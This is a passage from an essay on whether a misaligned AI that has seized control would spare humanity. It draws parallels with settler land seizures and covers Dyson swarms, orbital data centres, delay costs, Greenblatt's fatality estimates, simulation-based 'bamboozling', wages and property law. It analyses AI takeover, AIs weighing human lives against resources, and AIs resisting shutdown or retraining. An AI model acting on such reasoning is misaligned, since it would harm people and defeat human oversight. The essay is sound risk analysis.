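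Orbiting collectors could turn edge-on to the Sun instead, like the slats of a blind. Each would have to do this for only about seven minutes a year on average. But each would need sensors, a way to turn, and replacement when it broke, so Earth's daylight would depend on maintenance for as long as the swarm lasted.

The swarm outside Earth's orbit would surround the planet with warm machines, so it may be less kind than it sounds. If the machines were just beyond Earth's orbit, their heat could make the planet unliveable unless they radiated nearly all of it outwards. The swarm would also need at least seven times the area of one at Mercury's distance.

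### The factories are on Earth

An AI that had just taken over could not build a Dyson swarm right away. It would have nothing on Mercury, and every mine, chip plant and rocket it controlled would be on Earth.

The seed factory for Mercury would also have to come from Earth. At the plan's average pace, the swarm would take about fifteen years to collect as much power as the sunlight Earth absorbs. An economy on Earth that doubled every year would make much of the planet too hot for people in about ten years. If the AI pursued both at once, people could be dead well before space became the larger part of its economy.

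A very capable AI might get to Mercury faster than that, but the same skills would also help it on Earth. Human miners know about the metal in asteroids and still dig in Australia. Better robots would make mining cheaper in both places. The hopeful argument depends on resources from space becoming cheaper than those on Earth, but it often shows only that they would be cheaper for an AI than they are for us.

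An AI might also consume the Earth to prepare for expanding into space. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that consuming the Earth would probably supply more than enough computing power to work out how to consume the Sun. It does not explain why an AI would need that much. If a small fraction of that computing power were enough, the AI would have less reason to consume the Earth first.

Soares's point that an indifferent AI can harvest both Earth and space also applies here, so the Sun's size is no reason to leave Earth alone. The AI would leave Earth alone only if harvesting it were more trouble than it was worth, and in the early years Earth would be the easiest place to harvest because all the equipment would already be there.

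### What data centres in orbit cost

Companies are now trying to find out when it pays to put computers in space. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher and planned a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). In November Google ordered a launch from Blue Origin for more satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

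On 25 November the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). The project is called Starmind, and the chip maker NVIDIA has designed a computing platform for it (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). A Chinese group has 12 satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single NVIDIA chip in 2025.

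In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year by Starship, its largest rocket. Regulators have cleared about 145 a year, and Starship has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work at Viasat, one of the companies that petitioned in the case. Forethought estimates that 145 launches could carry data centres that use about half a billion watts, or roughly 1% of what the world's data centres use now.

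Launches account for most of the extra cost of expanding into space. Forethought estimated that running a billion-watt data centre for five years would cost $37 billion to $43 billion on land. In orbit it would cost $48 billion if launches cost $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Launches cost about $1,500 a kilogram at the time, so the price would have to fall about fifteenfold for orbit to compete. Forethought thinks this could happen within three to five years if Starship's development goes well.

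Other estimates are more pessimistic. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that building and launching the satellites would together have to cost $250 to $1,000 a kilogram. He notes that launching on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that computing costs about 4.4 times as much in orbit as on land and expected the two costs to be equal around 2040, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *研究称太空数据中心基础设施成本是地面17倍 经济性存疑* (2026).

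Cooling is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and Turyshev's design needs 2,500 square metres of radiators for each million watts of computing. Forethought thinks light carbon-fibre panels could radiate the heat for 2% to 5% of the total cost, though nobody has flown them at that scale. Broken chips may be a bigger problem because no technician can replace them. If they failed at about 9% a year, the rate in one large cluster on the ground, an orbital data centre would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *will we really put data centers in space* thought it optimistic to assume that chips would last as long in orbit as on the ground.

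Dollar prices may mean little to an AI that has taken over, but building and launching things would still take energy and materials. Starship burns about 30 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it delivers. A satellite weighing about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, near the lower end of Turyshev's range, would have to run for about five months to generate as much energy as that propellant contained. Binder's system of plastic solar film, batteries and a power line would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. The satellite is close to today's technology while Binder's design exists only on paper, so better satellites would narrow the gap. But an AI that wanted to grow quickly would have a clear reason to cover the ground with solar film first.

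A takeover would also make space less attractive than it is now. Forethought cites waits of up to five years to join the electricity grid in parts of the United States and an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of data-centre projects by the middle of 2025. Data centres in orbit have no neighbours to object. An AI that could ignore objections on Earth would have one less reason to go to space and, like the settlers, could get land more cheaply once its holders could no longer refuse.

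Even a million data centres in orbit would still depend on Earth's economy, because people on Earth would mine their metal, make their chips and burn fuel to launch them. The hopeful argument requires mines and factories in space that can build more mines and factories, and none of the projects of 2026 is close to that.

### Open land farther west

The settlers also had somewhere else to go. In 1830 the United States claimed an enormous territory west of the Mississippi where very few of its citizens lived. White Georgians still wanted Cherokee land because it was next to their own farms, roads and markets. The western territory did not protect the Cherokee, and it gave the government somewhere to send them, even though other Native nations already lived there.

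This fits the county-by-county record of land loss, in which settlers mostly took the nearest profitable land. Their choice depended on how much they could earn from a place after the cost of getting there, so land a thousand miles away had to be much better to attract them.

From the 1840s, hundreds of thousands of emigrants crossed the Great Plains to reach Oregon and California. Many thought the Plains were too dry to farm and did not want to settle there. This is the best precedent for an AI that passes over Earth on its way to something richer, and for some years the Plains nations kept most of their land.

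But the emigrants did a good deal of damage to land they didn't want. Their cattle ate the grass along the Platte River, and they cut down what little timber there was. Then railways made the Plains worth having, and within a few decades the United States had taken most of them too. The emigrants came from outside the Plains, whereas AIs would be starting on Earth and would need its mines and power plants until they had built others.

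## How much would it cost to spare humans, and would an AI pay it?

An AI that started on Earth could still spare the people there by holding back its industry, or by moving them somewhere safe before it wrecked their surroundings. Either would take time. For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, that lost time would account for the largest part of the eventual resources it gave up by leaving humans alive.

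### What a month is worth

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are steadily becoming impossible to reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion a year. A month's delay loses a twelfth of that, about 2 parts in 100 billion.

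Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that about three become unreachable each year. A delay of a million years would put only 0.02% of them out of reach. Slower spacecraft could reach far fewer galaxies, but at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light, a given delay would reduce that number by almost the same proportion.

EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar estimate with a cruder argument. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect its resources to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of their value in a year. Ord's figure is more precise, but it depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the universe's expansion permanently stopped accelerating, galaxies would not become unreachable in this way, and a month's delay would lose even less.

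Ord was advising humans, who he thinks can take their time. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, he wrote that the relative loss is what matters. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. An AI that thought the same way would consider a month's delay a very small loss.

### Three ways to keep people alive

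An AI could spare humans by keeping Earth liveable, by keeping people in shelters while ruining the rest of the planet, or by uploading them, which means scanning their brains and running copies of their minds on computers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping Earth liveable would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. He thinks keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources, and would delay industry by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks uploading might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

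Greenblatt doesn't show how he got these figures, but a rough calculation can test whether they are about the right size. Suppose an AI economy doubles every year. If it gives up half its factories to look after people, it needs a year to recover and stays a year behind from then on. If it gives up a share f of its capacity, it falls log₂[1/(1 − f)] years behind, so giving up 5.6% puts it a month behind.

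A person needs about 100 watts of food. If the AI grows this food indoors and 1% of the electricity ends up in the food, feeding eight billion people would take 80 trillion watts, four times what humanity uses for everything today. The AI therefore couldn't shelter everyone in its first year. But after seven doublings it would use 128 times as much energy as humanity does now, and the food would take about 3% of that, which would delay its growth by 17 days. It would also have to build the shelters and move people into them, so Greenblatt's estimate of a month is believable. The AI could not wait long to do this, because two or three years later its waste heat could make large areas too hot for the people still outside.

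To keep Earth liveable, the AI would have to limit its industry there and grow mostly in space. Suppose it kept that industry to a hundredth of the size it would otherwise have reached, and so began in space with a hundredth of the equipment. It would start between six and seven doublings behind. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury averages one doubling every seven or eight months. At that pace, the AI would reach each later size about four years late. The loss from this delay would be about 8 parts in 10 billion, just under Greenblatt's billionth. Leaving a gap in the finished swarm for Earth's daylight would add a few days at most to the delay.

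| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| A liveable Earth | About 4 years | 8 parts in 10 billion |
| People in shelters | About a month | 2 parts in 100 billion |
| Uploads, at Greenblatt's figure | Less than 2 days | 1 part in a trillion |

Two days seems too short to scan eight billion brains, and nobody has the technology to do it yet. As with shelters, the AI would have to reach everyone before they died, so uploading people may not require much less of the AI than keeping them alive. Many people also would not consider uploading survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection.

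Once an AI had spread to other stars, sparing people would take almost none of its resources. Ord puts the number of stars in reach at between 10^21 and 10^23. The AI would lose one of them if it let humanity keep the Sun forever, whereas a month's delay would lose it more than 10 billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies advanced AI, wrote in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much energy compared with the people themselves.

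These estimates assume that the AI's economy grows very quickly. If it doubled every two years, the delays would be twice as long. The estimates also assume that people stay on Earth, since a humanity free to expand into space would take a much larger share.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

A low price doesn't mean that anyone will pay it. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2024 with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune as Earth gets of the Sun's light is $77. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argued that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich, and that superintelligences won't spare Earth its sunlight just because the Sun is big. (A month's delay is a smaller request. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $3.)

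Yudkowsky later complained that people had read too much into this, because he had not meant that Arnault never gives money away. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something, but he would do it because he wanted that thing, and his $170 billion would explain very little. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would pay for fewer than three billion things, out of far more that he could choose. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI would hardly need a large solar system if it did want to keep people alive. Human bodies run on about 800 billion watts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

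This is a good answer to the people he was arguing with, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI would do. Arnault can't give $77 to everyone who would like it, because that would cost over $600 billion, while an AI would face one request from one species. Arnault's $77 would also be a gift, whereas people on Earth would be asking the AI not to take what they already live on. Most people who would never send a stranger $77 would not steal $77 from one either, even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught.

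But people hold back from stealing because they care, at least slightly, about not harming others. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that doesn't care about this at all, and he needs some other argument to show that AIs would be like that.

### Causes people barely care about

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident in that claim. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's combined income is about $100 a year. He wrote that people would spend much more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would be equivalent to humanity losing less than $2,000 a year.

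He expects AIs to have mixed motives too, because the process that forms preferences is messy in people and looks messy in AI. He also thinks there are many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could see someone arguing that the chance of this is as low as 50%, but not 10%.

When so little is at stake for the AI, a very weak preference is enough to decide whether it spares humans, and Christiano accepts that it could prefer not to. An AI might mildly dislike humans, or might want Earth in particular to become a giant data centre.

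We have little evidence to decide between him and Yudkowsky. Humans are the only known species that can destroy others at will or choose to protect them. People spend a good deal on conservation, but that has not saved the orangutans' forests. Training might teach language models to care about people, or only to act considerately when someone rewards them for it.

### Caring about people as they are

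Soares worries more about what exactly an AI would care about. He told Christiano it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he thinks that getting it to care even slightly about actual humans, and to keep caring once it is extremely capable and has thought through its values, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people intend).

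His example was people who preserve nature. They might remove the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, until it was no longer the nature they set out to preserve. An AI that was fond of humanity in the same way might replace it with an improved imitation. Dog breeding is a milder, real-life example. People love dogs, but have bred some into shapes that make it hard for them to breathe.

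Christiano has replied that someone who wanted to help weaker creatures would normally notice if the creatures hated the help and try something else. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs might pick up a general respect for other beings' boundaries from human culture. That would give them a reason to leave existing humans alone, though not to create new ones. This suggestion largely avoids Soares's objection, because an AI that leaves people alone doesn't need a view on what sort of people are best.

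But this AI would already have taken over the world, which we would not expect of one that respects boundaries. A sceptical reader of Redwood Research's notes made a similar point about kindness. He argued that if developers managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake, it probably would not take over, so the AIs that do take over are likely to be the ones where developers failed. Perhaps an AI could want control and still refuse to kill people, as some human conquerors have, but surveys of how kind AIs are in general would overstate the kindness of those that take over.

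### When slight care is not enough

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might give up nothing to spare them. The same reader imagined an AI that minds one human death as much as losing a thousandth of a star. It would give up eight million stars to save eight billion people, so the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion for their sake. But by Ord's figures a year's delay loses at least 150 billion stars, so this AI would wait less than half an hour. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at well over a star.

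This AI adds up everything it values. One more star is worth as much to it when it has a billion trillion as when it has none, so it would never consider a quarter of a galaxy negligible. The AI's wealth therefore doesn't help people, because the more it could do in the meantime, the more it would give up by sparing them.

Other AIs might value each extra star less as they acquired more. Suppose an AI values every doubling of its resources equally. A month's delay would then deprive it of about a 40-billionth of the value of one doubling, and it would spare people if it cared about them more than that.

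Greenblatt has answered that by a small motivation he means a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He has in mind something like the ordinary human reluctance to kill, which people don't usually weigh against what they would gain by killing. A small motivation in this sense would be enough to make a patient AI spare people. But it is also less likely to arise, since an AI that was only a little fond of people might not have it.

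### An AI in a hurry

By waiting, the AI loses the galaxies that slip out of reach in the meantime. It would lose more if it also preferred to have things sooner. A discount rate measures how much less an agent values a gain for each year it is delayed. If each year of delay halves a gain's value to the AI, then after a month the gain keeps 0.5^(1/12), or 94.4%, of its value, a loss of nearly 6%.

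| Value lost for each year of delay | Value lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|
| None, apart from lost galaxies | 2 parts in 100 billion |
| 1% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% |

If an AI discounts the future by only 1% a year, a month's delay loses it about 50 million times as much value through discounting as through lost galaxies. Greenblatt thinks a small motive to spare humans might fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year is enough to reach a millionth, so an AI could be far more patient than any human and still not be patient enough to spare humans.

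Impatience would also change what the AI wanted. If it discounted future gains by 1% a year, it would care practically nothing about the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away. If it halved the value of a gain for each year of delay, the energy from a swarm finished in 31 years would be worth about a two-billionth of the same energy today. Nearly everything such an AI could hope to gain would be on Earth, in mines and power plants that it could use right away.

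Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, since much of the reward would come too late to interest them. They would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead, which is somewhat reassuring if humans offer one in time.

Nobody knows how patient a superintelligence would be. Developers mostly train today's agents on tasks that last hours or days, which might make later systems short-sighted or might not affect how they value the future. Even a perfectly patient AI could have reasons to hurry, such as a race with other AIs.

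### Could somebody else pay?

An AI that didn't care about people might still preserve them if someone gave it something in return. In the simplest case, the AI later meets an alien civilisation that would trade something for living humans. Soares agrees that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. This would be a poor rescue, because the people would probably have died in the ordinary sense long before anyone revived them.

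A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each work out what the other would do, and each keeps its side of the bargain because it expects the other to do the same. In a large enough universe, some civilisation might have kept control of its AIs. It could devote a little of its territory to something our AI wanted if it predicted that our AI would spare us.

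*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends ideas of this kind and traces them to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed a version he called anthropic capture. In one version, a successful civilisation runs simulations in which an AI believes it has taken over, and rewards the AIs that spare people. An AI in the real world could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case.

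Suppose the reward is a billionth of everything the AI could get by taking over for real. A patient AI loses 2 parts in 100 billion by waiting a month for people's sake, so it should spare them if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that it is being tested. A reward of this size would not be enough for an impatient AI that loses 6% by waiting.

Payments like this might not save anyone. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is not obvious the AI would care about such arrangements, and that the possible payers might have better uses for their resources. His sceptical reader put the chance of rescue by humans elsewhere at only 1%, reasoning that if AI kills us, humans probably lose almost everywhere, and the few survivors would have little to offer. The reader put the chance of rescue by alien buyers at 5% to 10%. Many of these aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, believing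 that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for the loss of humanity.

Soares said that one theory of this kind of cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. If distant parties can persuade an AI, some of them might also reward it for threatening or hurting humans. Greenblatt mentions this possibility but considers it unlikely.

Even so, Greenblatt gives more weight to payment than to the AI's own kindness, which he puts at roughly 50%. Someone who thinks outside payment is far-fetched should therefore be quite a bit more pessimistic than he is.

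### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt turned these considerations into probabilities. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The figures are his own judgements and assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over.

He thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, from their own preferences or from outside payment. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing each other, or might never get around to it. He notes that people and organisations almost never follow through on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (85% × 80% = 68%).

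Two adjustments make this slightly more hopeful. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care a good deal more about keeping humans alive, enough to use over a thousandth of their resources on it. This lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

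He then adds the other ways that AIs might kill people:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| Everything together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

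The last row follows only roughly from the others. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, and in the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. Three-quarters of 35% is about 26%, and adding the 25% from extinction brings expected deaths to about half of everyone alive. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and he later revised it to about 20%. He acknowledged that both numbers were rough, but this is a big change for a question with so little evidence.

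Most of the disagreement is about the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little about sparing people, whether out of kindness or because of payment. Greenblatt puts the chance from kindness alone at 50%, which would lower the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 40%. The sceptical reader could not go above 10% to 15% even with payment included. On his figure, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is around 10%, so industrial expansion alone would probably kill most people. Both accept that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources.

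Soares also replied to Greenblatt that he expects any weak preferences an AI had about humans to become distorted, so that the people alive now would not be what it most wanted. He thought Greenblatt's probability of a rescue by aliens was too high for such a specific outcome. *If Anyone Builds It* calls survival scenarios in general niche and says it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. It compares hoping for them to drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might save you and leave you paralysed.

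This is a good argument against building the AI, but it doesn't show that 25% is too low. Greenblatt says his estimate should hardly affect what people do about AI risk, because takeover would be terrible even if most people survived. His cost arithmetic is fairly solid for a patient AI. The 85% is much less certain, and I would not be surprised if someone equally well informed put it at 30%.

### What settlers would have had to give up

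Settlers would have had to give up far more than this to leave Native nations their land. Those nations' earliest documented territories covered roughly nine-tenths of what is now the contiguous United States, and most of the country the settlers built would not have fit in the rest.

A month's delay would lose a patient AI about the same share of what it could eventually reach as 130 square metres is of the contiguous United States, roughly the floor area of a family house. The four-year delay needed to keep Earth liveable would correspond to less than a football pitch. No settler society could have spared the people in its way by giving up so small a share of the land it wanted.

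But the land the United States took from the Cherokee in 1835 was also a small share of what it had, less than 1% of the country. The Georgians who pushed hardest for it, though, did not own the rest of the country and wanted farms and gold within their own lifetimes, so the Cherokee Nation's land was a large share of what they could hope to have. An AI that cared only about the next few years would see Earth in much the same way, even if it could reach many galaxies by waiting.

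## Would trade or property rights protect humans?

A coloniser who cares nothing for the people in his way may still leave them alone if he needs them or relies on the same laws that protect their land. For about two centuries, Europeans in much of northern North America depended on Indigenous people.

European traders came for beaver pelts, which hatters in London and Paris made into felt. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis call Indigenous people the "primary agents" of this trade because they hunted the animals, carried the pelts to the trading posts and helped to feed the Europeans there. Traders also relied on their knowledge of the country, and many traders married Indigenous women. The Canadian Museum of History's *Newcomers from Two Directions* describes these marriages as a way of strengthening the partnership.

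Indigenous traders bargained well while they had more than one buyer. At Fort Albany, a Hudson's Bay Company post, an index of what they received for their furs stayed near 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when European fur prices rose and a French competitor arrived, and kept climbing.

But the higher prices encouraged people to hunt more beaver than the region could replace. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver skins a year in the early eighteenth century and only 3,600 in 1770. In 1821 the two big northern companies merged, leaving most hunters with a single buyer until the late 1840s. Fashionable hats also changed from beaver to silk.

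Fisher (1974), in *Indian-European relations in British Columbia*, argues that fur traders were neither able nor willing to force major changes on Indigenous societies. He dates the shift to 1858, when gold miners came, followed by settlers. These newcomers wanted different things from the traders and had the power to force major changes. By 1890, Indigenous people had become "irrelevant" to the province that settlers were building.

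Indigenous people made up most of British Columbia's workforce in farming, fishing and trapping until the railway from eastern Canada was finished in 1885. In an interview for TRU Open Learning's *Unit 13*, the historian John Lutz calls that year a turning point, because white immigrants could now arrive from Montreal in five or six days. But Indigenous people's work had not protected their land even before then. The colonial government cut back their reserves in the 1860s, while it still depended on their labour.

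AIs that had just taken over might need people, as the fur traders needed hunters, to run the mines, repair the power lines and replace broken chips until there were enough robots to do this work. Binder expects the United States would need several years to build an economy that robots could run, so the AIs might depend on people for only a few years, whereas the fur trade lasted two centuries. People could also make themselves less useful through their own work, much as the hunters did by depleting the beaver. For example, a company that pays to record a worker's movements to train a robot needs to buy that recording only once.

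### Gains from trade are not a living

The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that people could remain useful even if AIs did everything better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant who needs a full hour charges $300, so hiring the accountant saves her $200. The accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns because the accountant gives up less than the lawyer does to complete them.

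A lawyer runs short of hours, but an AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein think it would run short of computer chips or energy instead. Suppose its only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may hire people to look after its machines, because repair robots would use chips that could be searching for primes. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy is scarce and the AI can do the repairs with less of it than people would, Salib and Goldstein say it will want to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

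An AI economy that kept doubling on Earth would press hard on both energy and land, so the favourable case may not last.

Even when trade continues, it may not pay enough to live on. In the tax example, $300 may not cover the accountant's rent. Anton Korinek explained in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* that the theory predicts both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that either can make a living from it.

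Trade can benefit both a worker and her employer and still leave her to starve. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person. Suppose a hectare rents for 100 a year, so the land that feeds one person costs 20. She can afford that because she earns 50, the most any employer will pay her when a machine can do the same work for 50. Then AIs start to want the land for solar farms and factories, and the rent rises to 10,000. Her share of land now costs 2,000, while the machine can still do her work for 50. An employer would still gain by hiring her for 49, and she would still rather have 49 than nothing, but 49 is far too little to rent the land that feeds her.

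Her wage stopped covering her food when the rent passed 250, long before it reached 10,000. A hundredfold rise in rent is also plausible. The fifth of a hectare that supplies a person with about 100 watts of food could supply 20,000 watts of electricity if it were covered with solar panels producing 10 watts per square metre.

Better ways of making food could save her. If a factory turned half of that electricity into food, 20 square metres of panels would feed her.

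| | Low rent, ordinary farm | High rent, ordinary farm | High rent, food from a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hectare | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Land needed to feed one person | 2,000 m² | 2,000 m² | 20 m² |
| Cost of that land | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Highest wage | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Left for everything else | 30 | Nothing, and short by 1,950 | 30, less the cost of panels and factory |

But the technology that made food cheaper would probably make machines cheaper too. If a machine could eventually do her work for 10, she could not afford the factory food.

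### Could wages really fall that far?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that they probably will in the end. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) His starting point is a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

in which L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. AIs that can do any job count as labour, so building more of them has the same effect on wages as a huge rise in the number of workers.

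In a Cobb-Douglas production function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, output rises about 100-fold if labour and capital both grow 170-fold while land and technology stay the same. The rent on each hectare also rises about 100-fold, but the wage falls by about 40% because each worker has less land to work with. Rents and wages diverge this much even though land accounts for only a tenth of output, because the amount of land is fixed.

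Technology would not stay the same. Barnett thinks AIs may invent things quickly enough to keep wages steady or rising for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs will push wages down towards what it costs to run an AI. Human workers get tired and forget things, so Barnett expects an AI to do more work with the same energy. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

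The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He agrees that nobody will earn more than the cost of the computing that could replace them, and that labour's share of income will shrink towards zero. But he proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less outside the zone, the economy could increase its output by moving them into it.

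Restrepo acknowledges that the proof breaks down if other resources are scarce, since the people in the zone would have to compete with AIs for them, including the land the zone occupies. He thinks the damage would be limited because AIs would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. Native nations already had something like his zone, where they could have gone on living as before, and they lost it because settlers wanted the land.

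### Horses after the car

Horses are the usual example of workers that a machine made worthless. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that people would lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. Korinek (2019) quotes this comparison in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Feeding them had taken roughly a quarter of the country's cropland.

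Every worker has a comparative advantage in something, but that doesn't guarantee that their work is worth their upkeep. A horse in 1960 could pull a plough as well as its grandparents had, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he says that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. He also says that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an AI able to turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead of trading with the person.

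*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines alike as "entities" that work and use up goods to maintain themselves and multiply. Output depends on human work, machine work and a fixed supply of something like land or energy, and all of it goes to either people or machines. Supporting more machines leaves less for people until machines are productive enough to create a surplus, which can support more people than before. But the model also allows an economy without people, since machines can produce for other machines. In one version, if people receive only half of what they need to survive, half of them die.

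Very productive machines could feed everyone or nobody, depending on who controls what they make. Horses had no such control, since they couldn't own even the pasture they grazed on, and farmers decided how many to breed.

### People as landlords

The best reason to think people would do better than horses is that people own property. In the worked example, someone who owns a fifth of a hectare can eat from it whatever the rent is. The owner of a whole hectare can rent it out for 10,000, enough to feed five people.

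Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much richer even as wages collapse, because they will live on investments, rents and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenues grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They point out that rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century, though wealthy people would have preferred lower taxes. All three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this being true. Their forecast is still reasonable for people who keep control of their governments.

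Qatar's citizens also control the police, the army and citizenship law. After an AI takeover, people would own the assets but AIs would have the power, so humanity would be more like rich foreigners living in someone else's country than like the Qataris.

Humanity's share of wealth could also shrink. Korinek notes that AIs might accumulate resources within ordinary property law by being more productive or more patient than people. Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's capital and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend all their returns. If capital earns 10% a year, AIs will own half of it after 48 years. If it earns 100% a year, they will own half in less than seven. People would be no poorer than at the start, but AIs could outbid them for nearly anything, including farmland.

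### Would AIs keep the law?

AIs might respect human property because they would need property law themselves. An AI that spends three years building a chip factory needs to know that another AI won't take it. If AIs traded with each other under existing human law, a seizure of human farmland might make every owner, including the AIs, fear for their own property.

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a stake in that law before they become powerful enough to ignore it. At present, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals turn out to be wrong, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither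 had.

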